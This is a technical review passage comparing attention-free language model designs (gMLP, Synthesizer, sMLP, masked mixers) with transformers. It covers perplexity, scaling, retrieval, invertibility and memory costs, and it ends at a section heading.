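A month after Sun and Iyyer's paper, Liu and colleagues published gMLP, which mixes tokens with a learned matrix and a gate. They tested it on text in the setting of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in words hidden at random places in a passage. Here are the main results of their first comparison, in which all models had roughly 100 million parameters and saw 128 tokens at a time:

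| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with relative positions | 110M | 4.26 |
| The same, with mixing weights that depend only on position | 96M | 5.64 |
| MLP-Mixer | 112M | 5.34 |
| gMLP without the gate | 92M | 5.14 |
| gMLP | 102M | 4.35 |

Fixed mixing weights alone raised the loss by 0.19 to 0.28 nats over the transformer's. With the gate, the increase fell to 0.02. When Liu and colleagues made both models deeper, gMLP had the lower perplexity, at 3.79 against the transformer's 3.83 with about 190 million parameters, and 3.43 against 3.47 with about 360 million.

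The gMLP and BERT models had similar parameter counts, but gMLP did more computation per parameter. In the main runs, with 512 tokens of context, the base-size gMLP used 57% more arithmetic operations than BERT and still had slightly worse perplexity (4.28 against 4.17). The large gMLP used 26% more operations than the large BERT and had about the same perplexity (3.32 against 3.35).

After pretraining, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models, training them a little further on specific tasks. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, gMLP matched or beat BERT. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored lower than BERT in every comparison between models of similar size. The largest gap was on SQuAD 2.0, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage or recognize that the passage doesn't contain one.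 The base-size gMLP scored 70.1 and the base-size BERT 78.6, while the large gMLP scored 78.3 and the large BERT 81.0.

The tasks on which gMLP lost ground require comparing two pieces of text, so Liu and colleagues guessed that attention was helping to line them up. To test this, they added a small attention module to each block, with its output feeding into the gate. The module had one head of size 64, compared with 12 heads totaling 768 in BERT's base model. The hybrid, aMLP, beat BERT on both measures. At base size, its perplexity was 3.95 and its SQuAD 2.0 score was 80.9. The large version, with one head of size 128, scored 85.4 on SQuAD 2.0, 4.4 points above the large BERT. Plots of the attention weights on MNLI examples showed that the small modules were mostly matching words in one sentence with words in the other.

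This is good evidence that a transformer has far more attention than it needs for such tasks, but weak evidence that a model can do without it entirely. A gMLP with no attention scored 82.1 on SQuAD 2.0, beating the large BERT, but it had 941 million parameters to BERT's 336 million and used more than three times as many operations.

Results on the hidden-word task are also weak evidence of how well a model generates text. If "Walden" is hidden in "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a model that can see "Pond" right after the gap needs little else to fill it. A next-token model has to predict "Walden" from "The water of" alone. Fixed weights on the two or three nearest words help much more when those words are on both sides of the gap. A causal gMLP also keeps only half of its mixing matrix, so a perplexity of 4.35 on hidden words doesn't show how well it would predict the next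 token.

### Does the gap shrink or grow with size?

Liu and colleagues concluded that gMLP improves with size as quickly as a transformer, and that a larger model can therefore always make up for a missing attention layer. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is a broader study of more than a hundred models from ten families, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. All were variations on an encoder-decoder, in which one network reads the whole input and another writes the output. But here the plain transformer improved fastest with size, and MLP-Mixer, which is simpler than gMLP, was among the designs that were hard to scale.

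In their experiments, lightweight convolutions, which mix nearby tokens with weights that do not depend on the text, fell further behind the transformer as the models grew. At about 16 million parameters, the convolutional model's loss was 0.03 nats higher than the transformer's, close enough to look like a tie. The gap was 0.20 nats at about 220 million parameters and 0.26 at two to three billion.

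These findings don't refute Liu and colleagues' results, because neither MLP-Mixer nor a lightweight convolution has gMLP's gate across positions, and MLP-Mixer was already well behind gMLP in their own comparison. But gMLP's good scaling was shown for one gated architecture on a two-sided task, with up to a few hundred million parameters, so it doesn't establish that fixed mixing weights scale well in general.

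In July 2022, Tay and colleagues used MLP-Mixer only in the encoder, the half that can use context from both directions, because, they wrote, mixers "have not been used in autoregressive decoding", meaning next-token generation. But two earlier models with fixed mixing weights had predicted the next token, and one of them came from a paper that also had Tay as first author.

### Next-token results from the Synthesizer

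The earlier model is the Synthesizer, which Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizer*, built by replacing the query-key scores of a transformer with something simpler. Its "random" variant computes

$$Y = \mathrm{softmax}(R)\,G(X)$$

where $G(X)$ plays the role of the values and $R$ holds one number for each pair of positions. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them, but they are the same for every text. In a later note, Tay and colleagues pointed out that this is essentially an MLP-Mixer layer with several heads and a softmax. The "dense" variant lets each token compute its own row of scores with a small feedforward network. The weights then depend on the token that receives information, but not on the tokens it receives information from.

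One of their tests was next-token prediction on the Billion Word benchmark:

| Source of the mixing weights | Parameters | Perplexity | Loss relative to attention (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 70M | 38.21 | |
| Learned, the same for every text | 58M | 40.60 | +0.06 |
| Random and never trained | 53M | 50.52 | +0.28 |
| Computed from the receiving token | 53M | 40.88 | +0.07 |
| Attention plus the learned fixed weights | 70M | 40.05 | +0.05 |
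| Attention plus weights from the receiving token | 70M | 37.27 | −0.02 |

The second row is probably the best result for fixed mixing weights on next-token prediction from this period. The model had 17% fewer parameters than the transformer and did only 0.06 nats worse. Even fixed random weights gave a usable model, because the value vectors and feedforward layers can learn to work with any mixture they receive.

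The benchmark matters a great deal here, though, because Billion Word consists of isolated sentences, so no model can gain anything from the previous paragraph. When plotted, the learned weights formed a window over the nearest tokens, which is about the best a fixed matrix can do and is nearly enough for a 20-word sentence. Dauphin's convolutions also came closest to transformers on this dataset.

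Two statements in the paper slightly overstate the results in its table. The paper says the random variants stay within one or two points of the transformer on this task, but the closest is 2.4 points behind. It also says that adding synthetic weights to attention consistently improves on the transformer, but on this task adding the learned fixed weights gave a worse result.

As with gMLP, the weakness appeared on sentence pairs. Without attention in the encoder, the random variant scored 91.2% on SST-2, compared with 92.2% for the transformer. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 59.2%, compared with 76.9% for the transformer. Tay and colleagues also found that they mostly could not replace cross-attention, where the decoder has to find the relevant part of the encoder's output for each new text.

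### sMLP, an all-MLP model with billions of parameters

The largest attention-free language model of this kind before 2024 was sMLP, which Yu and colleagues at Meta built in 2022. It extends gMLP with a mixture of experts, in which each piece of data passes through only one of several alternative units, as in the Switch Transformer. Transformers with experts were already well established, but they put the experts in the feedforward layers and left attention unchanged.

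Most blocks in sMLP are ordinary causal gMLP blocks, but a few are sparse blocks with two expert layers each. The channel-mixing layer chooses an expert separately for each token, as in a mixture-of-experts transformer. The token-mixing layer splits the data by channel instead. Each of its experts is a spatial gating unit with its own mixing matrix, and it processes some of the channels at all positions. Each expert sits on its own graphics card, so the cards have to exchange data before and after token mixing, which takes some time.

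Yu and colleagues first tried a learned router in this token-mixing layer, but it leaked future tokens. With 32 experts, each choice can carry up to 5 bits, so the choices for four channels could in principle identify a future token from a vocabulary of 50,000. Training reinforces any such code because it makes the next token easy to predict. A mask can't prevent this, because the router makes only one decision per channel for the whole text, while attention has a separate score for each pair of positions.

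Each of their two remedies has a drawback. In the deterministic version, a fixed rule chooses the expert regardless of the text, and the layer is in effect a gMLP layer with 32 heads, one on each card. In the other version, which they called partial prediction, the router sees only the opening of the text. The choice of expert still depends on the input, but a fifth of every training text produces no predictions to learn from, and the model needs an opening passage before it can route anything. The main results are for the deterministic version, which is also more relevant to whether fixed weights are enough.

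The opponents were four transformers with experts, which differ in how they distribute tokens. GShard and the Switch Transformer learn a router and add a penalty for overloading some experts. Base Layers solves an assignment problem so that every expert gets equally many tokens, and HASH Layers assigns tokens with a fixed hash function. Yu and colleagues matched the arithmetic per token by changing the number of layers. The models in the smaller comparison had about 3.5 billion parameters and ran for 25,000 steps, and those in the larger comparison had between 9 and 10.3 billion and ran for 100,000:

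| Model | Perplexity, smaller run | Hours | Perplexity, larger run | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 19.26 | 27.5 | 14.5 | 198 |
| Switch Transformer | 15.31 | 20.7 | 10.45 | 120 |
| Base Layers | 18.16 | 21.1 | 20.36 (diverged) | 115 |
| HASH Layers | 13.57 | 21.1 | 16.69 | 100 |
| Switch Transformer, enlarged | | | 10.09 | 140 |
| sMLP | 13.46 | 20.4 | 9.84 | 112 |

The sMLP in the larger comparison had 9.41 billion parameters, while the matching Switch Transformer had 9.03 billion. The team therefore also trained a Switch Transformer with 10.31 billion parameters, which needed 15% more operations per token and still performed slightly worse than the sMLP.

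sMLP has the lowest perplexity in both comparisons, and that was a real achievement for an architecture without attention. This is also next-token prediction at a serious scale, so none of the objections to the hidden-word test apply.

### Was it twice as efficient?

Yu and colleagues concluded that sMLP trains twice as efficiently as the best transformers with experts, but their head-to-head results are much closer. In the smaller comparison, sMLP finished 3% sooner than HASH Layers and beat it by 0.008 nats, a gap that a different random start could plausibly reverse. Switch was a substantial 0.13 nats behind but took practically the same time.

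At the larger size, sMLP beat the regular Switch Transformer by 0.06 nats in 7% less time, and the enlarged Switch Transformer by 0.025 nats in 20% less time. The biggest difference in hours in either comparison was with GShard, which took 1.8 times as long as sMLP in the larger run but was never the strongest competitor.

The hours in the "time to quality" column seem to be the time each model took to complete the 25,000 steps, not the time it needed to reach a common perplexity, as the label suggests. In the smaller comparison, multiplying each model's hours by its speed gives between 13.4 and 14.1 billion words for all five.

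The factor of two might still be right as a ratio of how much training two models need to reach the same perplexity. Perplexity falls slowly late in training, so a model with a small lead at the end may have passed its rival's final score much earlier. A reader could estimate this ratio from the learning curves that Yu and colleagues plotted, but it would depend on the target perplexity and the choice of rival, and it would be a poor guide to how much better a model one gets from the same budget.

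The larger comparison is also weakened because two of the four baselines didn't train properly. Base Layers diverged, and HASH Layers, the strongest transformer at the smaller size, got a worse perplexity with a bigger model and more data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge stability problems with both. Smooth training is a practical advantage for sMLP, but these failures don't show that attention was the cause, because Switch also uses attention and trained well. The comparison is in effect between sMLP and Switch, and sMLP's perplexity was a few percent lower.

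It is also hard to say which part of sMLP produced those few percent. sMLP had 22 dense blocks and 7 sparse ones, where Switch had 7 of each, and sMLP also used a different method to assign tokens to its feedforward experts. No baseline was an sMLP with only its token mixing replaced by attention.

A separate comparison with dense models (models without experts) has a similar weakness. sMLP did better than both the dense transformer and gMLP, but its sparse blocks also contain experts for channel mixing, which would help a transformer as well. Among the dense models, splitting attention into several heads helped the transformer a lot, but giving gMLP 16 heads, each with its own mixing matrix, added parameters without helping.

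### Zero-shot tasks

To check whether low perplexity carried over to useful tasks, Yu and colleagues ran the larger models on six multiple-choice tests of common sense and reading, without examples or fine-tuning. Each model picked the answer option it scored as most likely. On average, sMLP got 68.15% right and Switch 67.84%. The other three mixture-of-experts transformers scored between 55% and 62%.

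They also quoted the published scores of a GPT-3 model, a dense transformer from OpenAI that uses about as much arithmetic per token as sMLP. It averaged 68.13% after training on 300 billion tokens, and sMLP matched that with a third of the data. Most of this data saving probably comes from the experts, because Switch, which has both experts and attention, came within 0.3 points of the same score with the same reduced data.

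The averages hide large differences between the tests. sMLP led Switch by 4 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect. The COPA scores are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 questions, so the lead may be only four answers. sMLP also led by about 2 points on HellaSwag and 1 point on StoryCloze, which both ask for the most sensible continuation of a short description or story.

On ReCoRD, sMLP scored 6.4 points below Switch and 8.7 below GPT-3. ReCoRD gives the model a news passage and a sentence with a missing name, which the model has to find in the passage. The fixed-window network, gMLP and the Synthesizer had all done badly on this kind of lookup. One test is weak evidence, and GShard, which has attention, scored a point lower than sMLP on it. Still, ReCoRD was the only one of the six tests on which sMLP lost to Switch.

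## Does a masked mixer train as well as a tuned transformer?

sMLP combined fixed mixing weights with gates and experts, so its results are a poor guide to how far fixed weights can go on their own. The masked mixer is a cleaner test, because it replaces attention and changes little else in a transformer. Badger first posted a comparison of the two in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The mixer came out slightly ahead of a well-tuned transformer on contexts shorter than 512 tokens and slightly behind on longer ones. Against a badly tuned transformer, it won easily.

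### Equal time on equal hardware

The first experiments used two million stories from TinyStories and a context of 512 tokens. Each model trained for 12 hours on the RTX 3060 or for 2.25 hours on the server with four V100s. Later runs took about 20 hours on the V100 server. They used 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-edu (web pages filtered for educational content) and about as much of FineMath (mathematical text).

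In most comparisons the two models have the same number of layers, with token vectors of 1,024 numbers in the mixer and 512 in the transformer. At these sizes they need about the same memory and time per step. The loss was worse when Badger widened the transformer to 1,024, which meant smaller batches, and when he narrowed the mixer to 512 and used larger batches. For each architecture he tuned the number of layers, the width, the batch size and the learning rate one at a time.

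### How tuning reversed the result

*Masked Mixer Language Models* reports that in the first runs, a small mixer reached a much lower loss on held-out stories after 12 hours than a small transformer did (2.20 versus 2.50). The mixer was ahead because it trained about six times as fast. After equal numbers of steps, the two losses were almost identical.

Badger then widened the transformer from 128 to 512 numbers per token, which brought its loss to 1.91, slightly worse than a mixer's 1.86. Finally, he cut its attention heads from 32 to 4, and the loss fell to 1.71, lower than any mixer reached on that card.

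| Model | One RTX 3060, 12 hours | Four V100s, 2.25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 32 heads | 1.91 | |
| Transformer, 8 heads | 1.77 | |
| Transformer, 4 heads | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Transformer, 2 heads | 1.73 | |
| GPT-1-style transformer | 1.89 | 1.77 |
| Mixer, one weight per pair of positions | 1.86 | 1.72 |
| Mixer, each output channel drawing on four input channels | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| The same, with an extra linear layer after the word vectors | | 1.71 |
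| Mixer, two heads | | 1.72 |
| Mixer, two heads, softmax on the weights | | 2.15 |

The number of heads matters so much because 32 is a setting for far larger models. It is the default in Llama 2, the Meta model whose design Badger used for his transformers. The smallest Llama 2 splits vectors of 4,096 numbers among its 32 heads, so each head gets 128. The small model's vectors have only 512 numbers, so each head gets 16 with 32 heads and 128 with four.

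Each attention head also takes time and memory because it needs its own table of scores. For a 512-token text, 32 heads fill about 8.4 million table entries per layer, and four heads fill about one million.

Badger's two accounts differ on how much of the gain from using fewer heads came from speed. *Masked Mixer Language Models* attributes most of it to speed. After half a pass through the data, a transformer with two heads had a loss of 1.98 and one with 16 heads had a loss of 1.90, so fewer heads helped only because the model got through more stories in 12 hours. The paper, by contrast, reports that four heads beat 32 even after equal numbers of steps. Both can be true if two heads are too few and 32 too many. On FineWeb-edu, four heads gave both the lowest loss per step and the fastest steps.

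The speed of attention also depends on software. FlashAttention 2 computes ordinary attention in small blocks, so the full table of scores never passes through the card's slower main memory. Badger says the transformer lost its lead on the V100 server because the server lacked this routine. There the best transformer reached 1.73 and the mixers 1.71 to 1.74, apart from the one with a softmax. The transformer had started at 1.82 and matched the mixers only after changes to the learning rate and batch size.

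There is also reason to doubt the tie. *Masked Mixer Language Models* reports a loss of 1.61 for a transformer on the same four V100s after the same 2.25 hours, and attributes it to FlashAttention 2, but also states that these cards can't run FlashAttention 2. Perhaps the run used another fast attention routine. *Masked Mixers II*, Badger's notes on the larger datasets, treats 1.61 and 1.71 as the best results for the transformer and the mixer. If the 1.61 is correct, the transformer led by 0.10 nats on the V100s and 0.11 on the RTX 3060, and the tie reflects a slow implementation of attention.

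Over the whole series on the RTX 3060, tuning improved the transformer by 0.79 nats and the mixer by 0.38. The mixer looked like the better architecture at every stage before the last. Badger called the comparison with the untuned transformer unfair and kept going, which is the main reason to trust the final numbers. A new architecture that beats a transformer with default settings may have won only because the transformer was untuned.

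### Variations on the mixer

Extra heads and channels did not consistently improve the mixer. The table has one loss per configuration, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. Width mattered more. On the RTX 3060, the plain mixer's loss fell from 2.15 with vectors of 256 numbers to 1.89 with 512 and 1.86 with 1,024. It was 2.07 with 2,048, but that model was too slow to train in the time available.

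The softmax raised the loss by 0.43 nats and perplexity by more than half. This is odd, because the Synthesizer also applies a softmax to its fixed weights and came close to attention. The order of operations may explain part of the difference. Badger set masked weights to zero rather than minus infinity, applied the softmax, and then masked the weights again. The softmax therefore gave the masked weights a positive share of the total, which the second mask removed. If all the weights in a row start out roughly equal, position 10 keeps only about 10/512 of its total weight. The result is therefore weak evidence that fixed weights need to include negative values or add up to something other than one.

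Badger also put a mixer layer and an attention layer in the same block. On the RTX 3060, this hybrid reached a loss of 1.67, compared with 1.71 for the transformer, but the gain came from a leak of future tokens. Some heavily padded stories had a loss of exactly zero, which isn't possible for a model that can't see the tokens it is predicting. The software library rearranged texts with padding on the left, so the mixer's triangular mask no longer lined up with them and let the model see future tokens. With padding on the right, the hybrid was no better than the transformer.

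The plain mixer also depends less on normalization than a transformer does. *Masked Mixers II* reports that a 16-layer mixer without normalization layers trained on FineWeb-edu with no spikes in its loss, and only somewhat less efficiently. Removing normalization from a transformer made its training unstable.

### The win over an early transformer

The mixer did beat an older transformer design, GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Badger used the Hugging Face implementation and tuned its learning rate, batch size and number of heads. GPT-1 reached 1.89 on the RTX 3060 and 1.77 on the V100s, behind the best mixers on both machines, and it also trailed on FineWeb-edu.

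Badger thinks this reflects unequal development. Modern transformers benefit from years of improvements, such as FlashAttention and rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key. He thinks seven years of similar work on mixers would very likely put them ahead, if his results carry over to larger datasets.

A masked mixer may train as well as a tuned transformer, but the GPT-1 comparison is weak evidence for this. The GPT-1 model had a higher loss on its training stories than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, typically produces this pattern, and it slows learning when there is too much data to overfit. Part of the mixer's lead may therefore be unrelated to attention. Mixers can also already use some improvements made since 2018, such as better initialization.

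### Longer contexts on web text

TinyStories is an easy test. *Masked Mixers II* reports that even a fully linear model learned to write grammatical stories from it. Badger therefore varied the context length on FineWeb-edu, adjusting the batch size so every step covered 65,536 tokens.

With short contexts, such as 32 or 128 tokens, the mixer trained more efficiently than the transformer. At 512 tokens its loss was about 2% higher, and at 1,024 the gap was larger. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, later trained a transformer on the same dataset to a loss of about 2.58. At that loss, 2% is roughly 0.05 nats, or 5% in perplexity, about half the gap on TinyStories.

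On FineMath too, the transformer was ahead on long contexts but not on short ones. Badger gives exact losses only for FineMath models that he also prepared for a retrieval test. The transformer reached a loss of 1.39 (perplexity 4.0), and a mixer trained with roughly the same compute reached 1.53 (4.6). A mixer with twice as many layers and half the width did worse, at 1.65 (5.2).

These numbers understate the mixer's performance because Badger put the filler tokens on the left, so that every text ended at the same position, as the retrieval test required. A transformer can mask these tokens for each text, but the mixer applied its weights to them as if they were words. Badger reports that this lowered the mixer's training efficiency.

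Two things could explain why the mixer does worse relative to the transformer as the context grows. A longer context contains more information that attention can look up by content. The mixer also has to learn more weights from fewer examples. A triangular matrix has 8,256 usable weights for 128 tokens and 131,328 for 512. Each weight applies to one pair of positions, so each text window uses it only once. A run of 200,000 steps covers 13 billion tokens, or about 100 million windows of 128 tokens but only 26 million of 512.

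*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) has evidence of this kind of difficulty. An MLP-Mixer learned ten times as fast as a transformer on a synthetic task with linear maps, but did worse than the transformer at predicting cellular automata, where each cell depends on a few neighbors. This was probably because the mixer had to learn the same local pattern separately at every position. That can't be the whole explanation for language, because Badger and Roland found that masked mixers trained more efficiently at equal compute than Toeplitz mixers, which share their weights across positions.

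The data preparation also changes at the context length where the ranking reverses. For contexts shorter than 512 tokens, Badger cut whole documents into pieces of equal length. For 512 and 1,024 tokens, he kept only the start of each document and padded short ones. Only the short-context models therefore trained on passages from the middle of documents. It's not obvious which architecture this favors.

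### Does attention throw information away?

Badger's own explanation builds on his argument that attention loses information about most tokens. This loss may help when a model has to turn many tokens into one prediction, but it should hurt when the output has to preserve the input. He therefore expected the mixer to do better the closer a task is to a one-to-one mapping. The results for short contexts fit this, since making one prediction from 32 tokens is closer to one-to-one than making one from 1,024.

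To measure the loss of information, he tried to run the models backward:

1. Feed a text to the model and record the numbers in its last layer.
2. Start again from random token vectors and adjust them by gradient descent for 500 steps, so that they produce nearly the same last layer.
3. Convert the vectors back to tokens and count the wrong ones.

This recovered nearly every token with untrained mixers, and it still did with larger mixers after training on TinyStories. With small transformers, it recovered few tokens or none.

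The information is not necessarily gone. A softmax never gives an earlier token a weight of exactly zero, so changing that token always changes the output a little. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the much stronger result that, with probability one, a randomly initialized transformer gives every possible input a different final vector at its last token, and that any finite amount of training by gradient descent preserves this. The proof uses the fact that all the parts of a transformer are smooth functions of its weights. Two different inputs can therefore share a final vector only for a set of weights with zero volume, which neither random initialization nor gradient descent will reach.

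They also compared about five billion pairs of texts in each of several models, including one trained on TinyStories, and found no exceptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models either, even after rounding their activations to 8 bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered texts from their vectors, which could have been hard to do even though the vectors are distinct. Their method finds the tokens one at a time, testing candidates until one reproduces the recorded vector at that position. It recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2. A different gradient-based search recovered nothing from the same model, although the vectors evidently contained the information.

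The amount of searching also matters. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used gradient descent to recover texts of 10 tokens. They recovered 14% exactly with 250 steps per token, 67% with 1,000, and 97.5% with 2,000 and a longer list of candidate tokens. Badger's search was weak, with 500 steps for a whole text, and he warned that another method might give different results.

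A more modest version of his idea still stands, in which attention keeps the information but leaves it in a form that is hard to use. But how easily a model's inputs can be recovered is a poor predictor of how well it trains. *Masked Mixer Language Models* reports that the transformers with two and four heads predicted stories best, even though their inputs were nearly impossible to recover. Training also made recovery harder for mixers and easier for transformers, which narrowed the gap between them.

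### Four tests of the explanation

Badger tested the idea on other tasks, including two-sided prediction, where the model sees the text on both sides of the missing token. Letting layers look both ways doesn't work, because the answer can travel forward in one layer and back in the next, so the loss in Badger's first attempt fell below 0.1 in less than half a pass through the data. To prevent this, he ran a forward stack and a backward stack side by side and added their outputs at the end.

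When the models predicted a missing word from context on both sides, the gap between mixer and transformer was almost the same as in ordinary next-token prediction. Badger reasonably concluded that the transformer's advantage does not come from filtering out the randomness of language, since two-sided context makes the missing word less random. But under his own hypothesis, as *Masked Mixers II* explains, the mixer should have fallen further behind, because two-sided prediction maps about twice as many tokens to one. It did not, so the result counts against both explanations about equally.

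The mixer's loss was 2.0% higher than the transformer's when the models predicted one token and 1.8% higher when they predicted two, a change too small to mean much. When they had to produce the last 256 tokens of a text in a single step from the first 256, they performed almost equally. The hypothesis predicts this, but both models did badly. Most words that far ahead are unpredictable for any model, and two models will look alike on a task that neither can learn.

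The most striking result was in autoencoding, where an encoder reads a text and passes only its final vector to a decoder, which has to reproduce the whole text. On TinyStories, with equal widths and numbers of layers, the mixer reached a loss of 3.66 and the transformer 4.99. A deeper mixer with more training time reached 1.37. *Masked Mixers II* suggests that mixers might be hundreds or thousands of times as efficient at autoencoding.

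Badger and Neligeorge later traced the difference to the decoder's input, which was the same encoder vector at every position. A mixer can still produce different words at different positions, because each position has its own row of weights. In a transformer decoder, identical inputs produce identical queries, keys and values, apart from the effect of the position encoding. They suspected that this encoding distinguishes the positions too weakly.

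The problem is even worse with standard rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys but not values. The attention weights at each position sum to one, so averaging identical values gives the same value whatever the weights are. Such a decoder can only make the same prediction at every position.

The transformer improved enormously when each position received a different slice of the vector. Mixers and transformers of the same size then trained about equally well, after adjusting for the mixer's faster steps. Autoencoders trained badly when the decoder was a transformer but not when the encoder was. This test no longer supports the original explanation, which requires the encoder to discard the text.

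The remaining test was retrieval, which means finding the right document for a query by comparing the query's vector with each document's vector. Badger had a Llama 3 model write one-sentence summaries of FineMath passages, then trained a mixer and a transformer on 380,000 pairs to give each summary a vector close to that of its passage. With 32 candidate passages, the mixer picked the right one 98.2% of the time and the transformer 95.0%. With 8,192 candidates, the figures were 70.6% and 50.4%.

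This advantage seems real. In a smaller experiment with 180,000 pairs and 32 candidates, a mixer of the same width as the transformer was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the transformer, although the mixer had trained with about half the compute and was much worse at next-token prediction.

The mixer also narrowly beat e5 Mistral Instruct, a retrieval model that Badger estimates had about 10,000 times as much pretraining compute and that scored 68.8% with 8,192 candidates. But the mixer was trained on summaries from the same dataset and the same Llama model as the test summaries. On easier summaries of FineWeb-edu passages, with 32 candidates, e5 Mistral Instruct was right nearly every time and the mixer was right 92.8% of the time.

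It is less clear that the mixer retrieves better because it keeps more of its input. Untrained mixers keep the most recoverable record of a text, yet Badger could not train a useful retrieval model from them. Training a mixer autoencoder for longer cut its reconstruction loss from 2.18 to 1.38 but hardly changed its retrieval accuracy. So masked mixers may well produce good document vectors for some other reason.

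### The scale of the evidence

All these models had tens or hundreds of millions of parameters and trained on at most about 10 billion tokens of distinct text, in runs of 30 hours or less on four V100s. Badger notes that newer cards such as Nvidia's H100 have special support for transformers, so the comparison would probably come out somewhat differently on them.

*Masked Mixers II* predicts that more compute would favor the mixer, because its gap with the transformer at 512 tokens narrowed during training. The mixer also gained on the transformer at 128 tokens. But no run was long enough to show the mixer overtaking at 512, and the evidence on model size points the other way. In Tay and colleagues' scaling experiments, lightweight convolutions, which also have fixed mixing weights, fell further behind the transformer as the models grew.

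## What do fixed mixing weights cost in parameters, memory and generation speed?

Fixed mixing weights save enough time and memory in training that Badger could make his mixers twice as wide as his transformers. How much they save depends on the length of the context, the attention software, and whether the model is being trained or generating text.

### One weight for every pair of positions

A causal mixing matrix for $n$ tokens needs one weight for each pairing of a position with itself or an earlier position, or $n(n+1)/2$ weights per layer. Attention stores $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and a fourth matrix that recombines the heads. Each has $d \times d$ entries, where $d$ is the vector length, regardless of how long the text is.

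| Context length | Mixing matrix, weights per layer | Attention with $d = 1{,}024$, weights per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 131,328 | 4.2 million |
| 1,024 | 524,800 | 4.2 million |
| 8,192 | 33.6 million | 4.2 million |
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 4.2 million |

With short contexts, the mixing matrix is much smaller than attention's weights. It becomes larger when the context length exceeds about 2.8 times the vector width, or 2,900 tokens here. Badger's code stores the whole square matrix, including the zeros, which doubles the matrix's memory use and lowers that threshold to 2,048 tokens.

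At 131,072 tokens, a length that many transformers can handle, a 16-layer mixer would have 137 billion mixing weights. Storing the full square matrix for a single layer would take 34 GB, even at two bytes per number. Badger and Roland call this quadratic growth in storage a significant disadvantage of the masked mixer for generating long texts.

### A fixed context length

The weights also limit a trained model to the context length it was trained on. A mixer trained on 1,024-token contexts has no row of weights for token 1,025. A transformer with rotary position encoding can process longer sequences, because it applies the same $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to every token and computes each position from a formula. Its predictions may get worse beyond the lengths it trained on.

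Extending the mixer requires adding rows and training them. Row 1,025 could start as a copy of row 1,024 shifted by one place, but this works well only if the weights depend mainly on the distance between tokens, and a full matrix does not require this.

The mixer learns local patterns separately at every position, so each layer has 1,023 independent weights, one for every row after the first, that set how much to take from the previous token.

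Later rows also get less training. Badger left the padding after short documents out of the loss, so the weights in row 900 learn only from documents with at least 900 tokens. Attention uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns near the start of a text also helps further on.

### Operations per layer

Yu and colleagues counted the parameters and arithmetic operations of the token-mixing layers in their dense models. The counts match a batch of two texts of 1,024 tokens, with vectors of 1,024 numbers:

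| Token-mixing layer | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention, 1 or 16 heads | 4.2 million | 12.9 billion |
| Spatial gating unit, 1 head | 1.05 million | 4.3 billion |
| Spatial gating unit, 16 heads | 16.8 million | 4.3 billion |

Adding heads to attention adds no parameters because the heads divide up the same four matrices. In the gating unit, each head has its own 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, so 16 heads need four times as many parameters as attention. sMLP spreads these parameters over 32 graphics cards.

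The gating unit needs only a third of attention's operations, but the saving shrinks as the context grows. Per text, attention's operations consist of two parts:

- Multiplying the token vectors by the four weight matrices takes $4nd^2$ operations, or 4.3 billion.
- Computing the scores and using them to average the values takes $2n^2d$ operations, or 2.1 billion.

The gating unit doesn't use the four matrices. It mixes 2,048 channels (half of the widened vector), so it needs $2{,}048\,n^2$ operations, which is again 2.1 billion. The part that grows with the square of the length is therefore the same size in both layers. At 8,192 tokens, attention would need 172 billion operations and the gating unit 137 billion, only 20% fewer.

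Yu and colleagues used the saved operations to add layers. Their gMLP had 41 layers and their transformer had 24, with equal operations and almost equal parameter counts.

The plain masked mixer has one weight per pair of positions and no gate, so at equal width it needs $n^2d$ operations to mix positions, half of attention's quadratic part. But in Badger's comparisons the mixer is twice as wide as the transformer, which makes the quadratic parts equal. Doubling the width also quadruples the operations in the channel mixing.

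In training, the quadratic part of the computation hardly matters until the context is much longer than the vectors are wide. On two H100 cards, Badger timed a later kind of mixer that still multiplies by a full-size matrix in training. Doubling the context from 512 to 1,024 tokens, while halving the batch to keep the number of tokens per step the same, slowed training by 3% with vectors of 1,024 numbers and by 23% with vectors of 128.

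### Training memory

In training, a mixer mainly saves memory. To compute the gradients, the training program must keep intermediate results from the forward pass. The gradient of a mixing weight $W_{ij}$ is the error signal at position $i$ times the input vector at position $j$, summed over channels and over the texts in the batch, so the program only has to keep the layer's input, one vector per token. Attention requires keeping the queries, keys and values, and a straightforward implementation also keeps a table of $n^2$ attention weights for every head and every text.

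Badger measured both architectures on an RTX 3060 with 12 GB of memory. Both models had 8 layers, and the transformer had 32 heads:

| Context length | Masked mixer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2,431 MB | 3,176 MB |
| 1,024 | 2,869 MB | 4,800 MB |
| 2,048 | 3,425 MB | 10,126 MB |
| 4,096 | 5,111 MB | did not fit |
| 8,192 | 10,527 MB | did not fit |

At 2,048 tokens, the transformer needs three times as much memory as the mixer. But at 8,192 tokens, the mixer's eight square matrices hold 537 million weights, which take 2.1 GB at four bytes each, and their gradients take another 2.1 GB. Badger's figures leave out the memory used by his optimizer, AdamW, which keeps two running averages per weight. These would add 4.3 GB and push the model past the card's limit.

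The transformer's figures are probably too high for a fair comparison, because the tuned version with four heads would need only an eighth of the memory for tables.

### Attention without the full table

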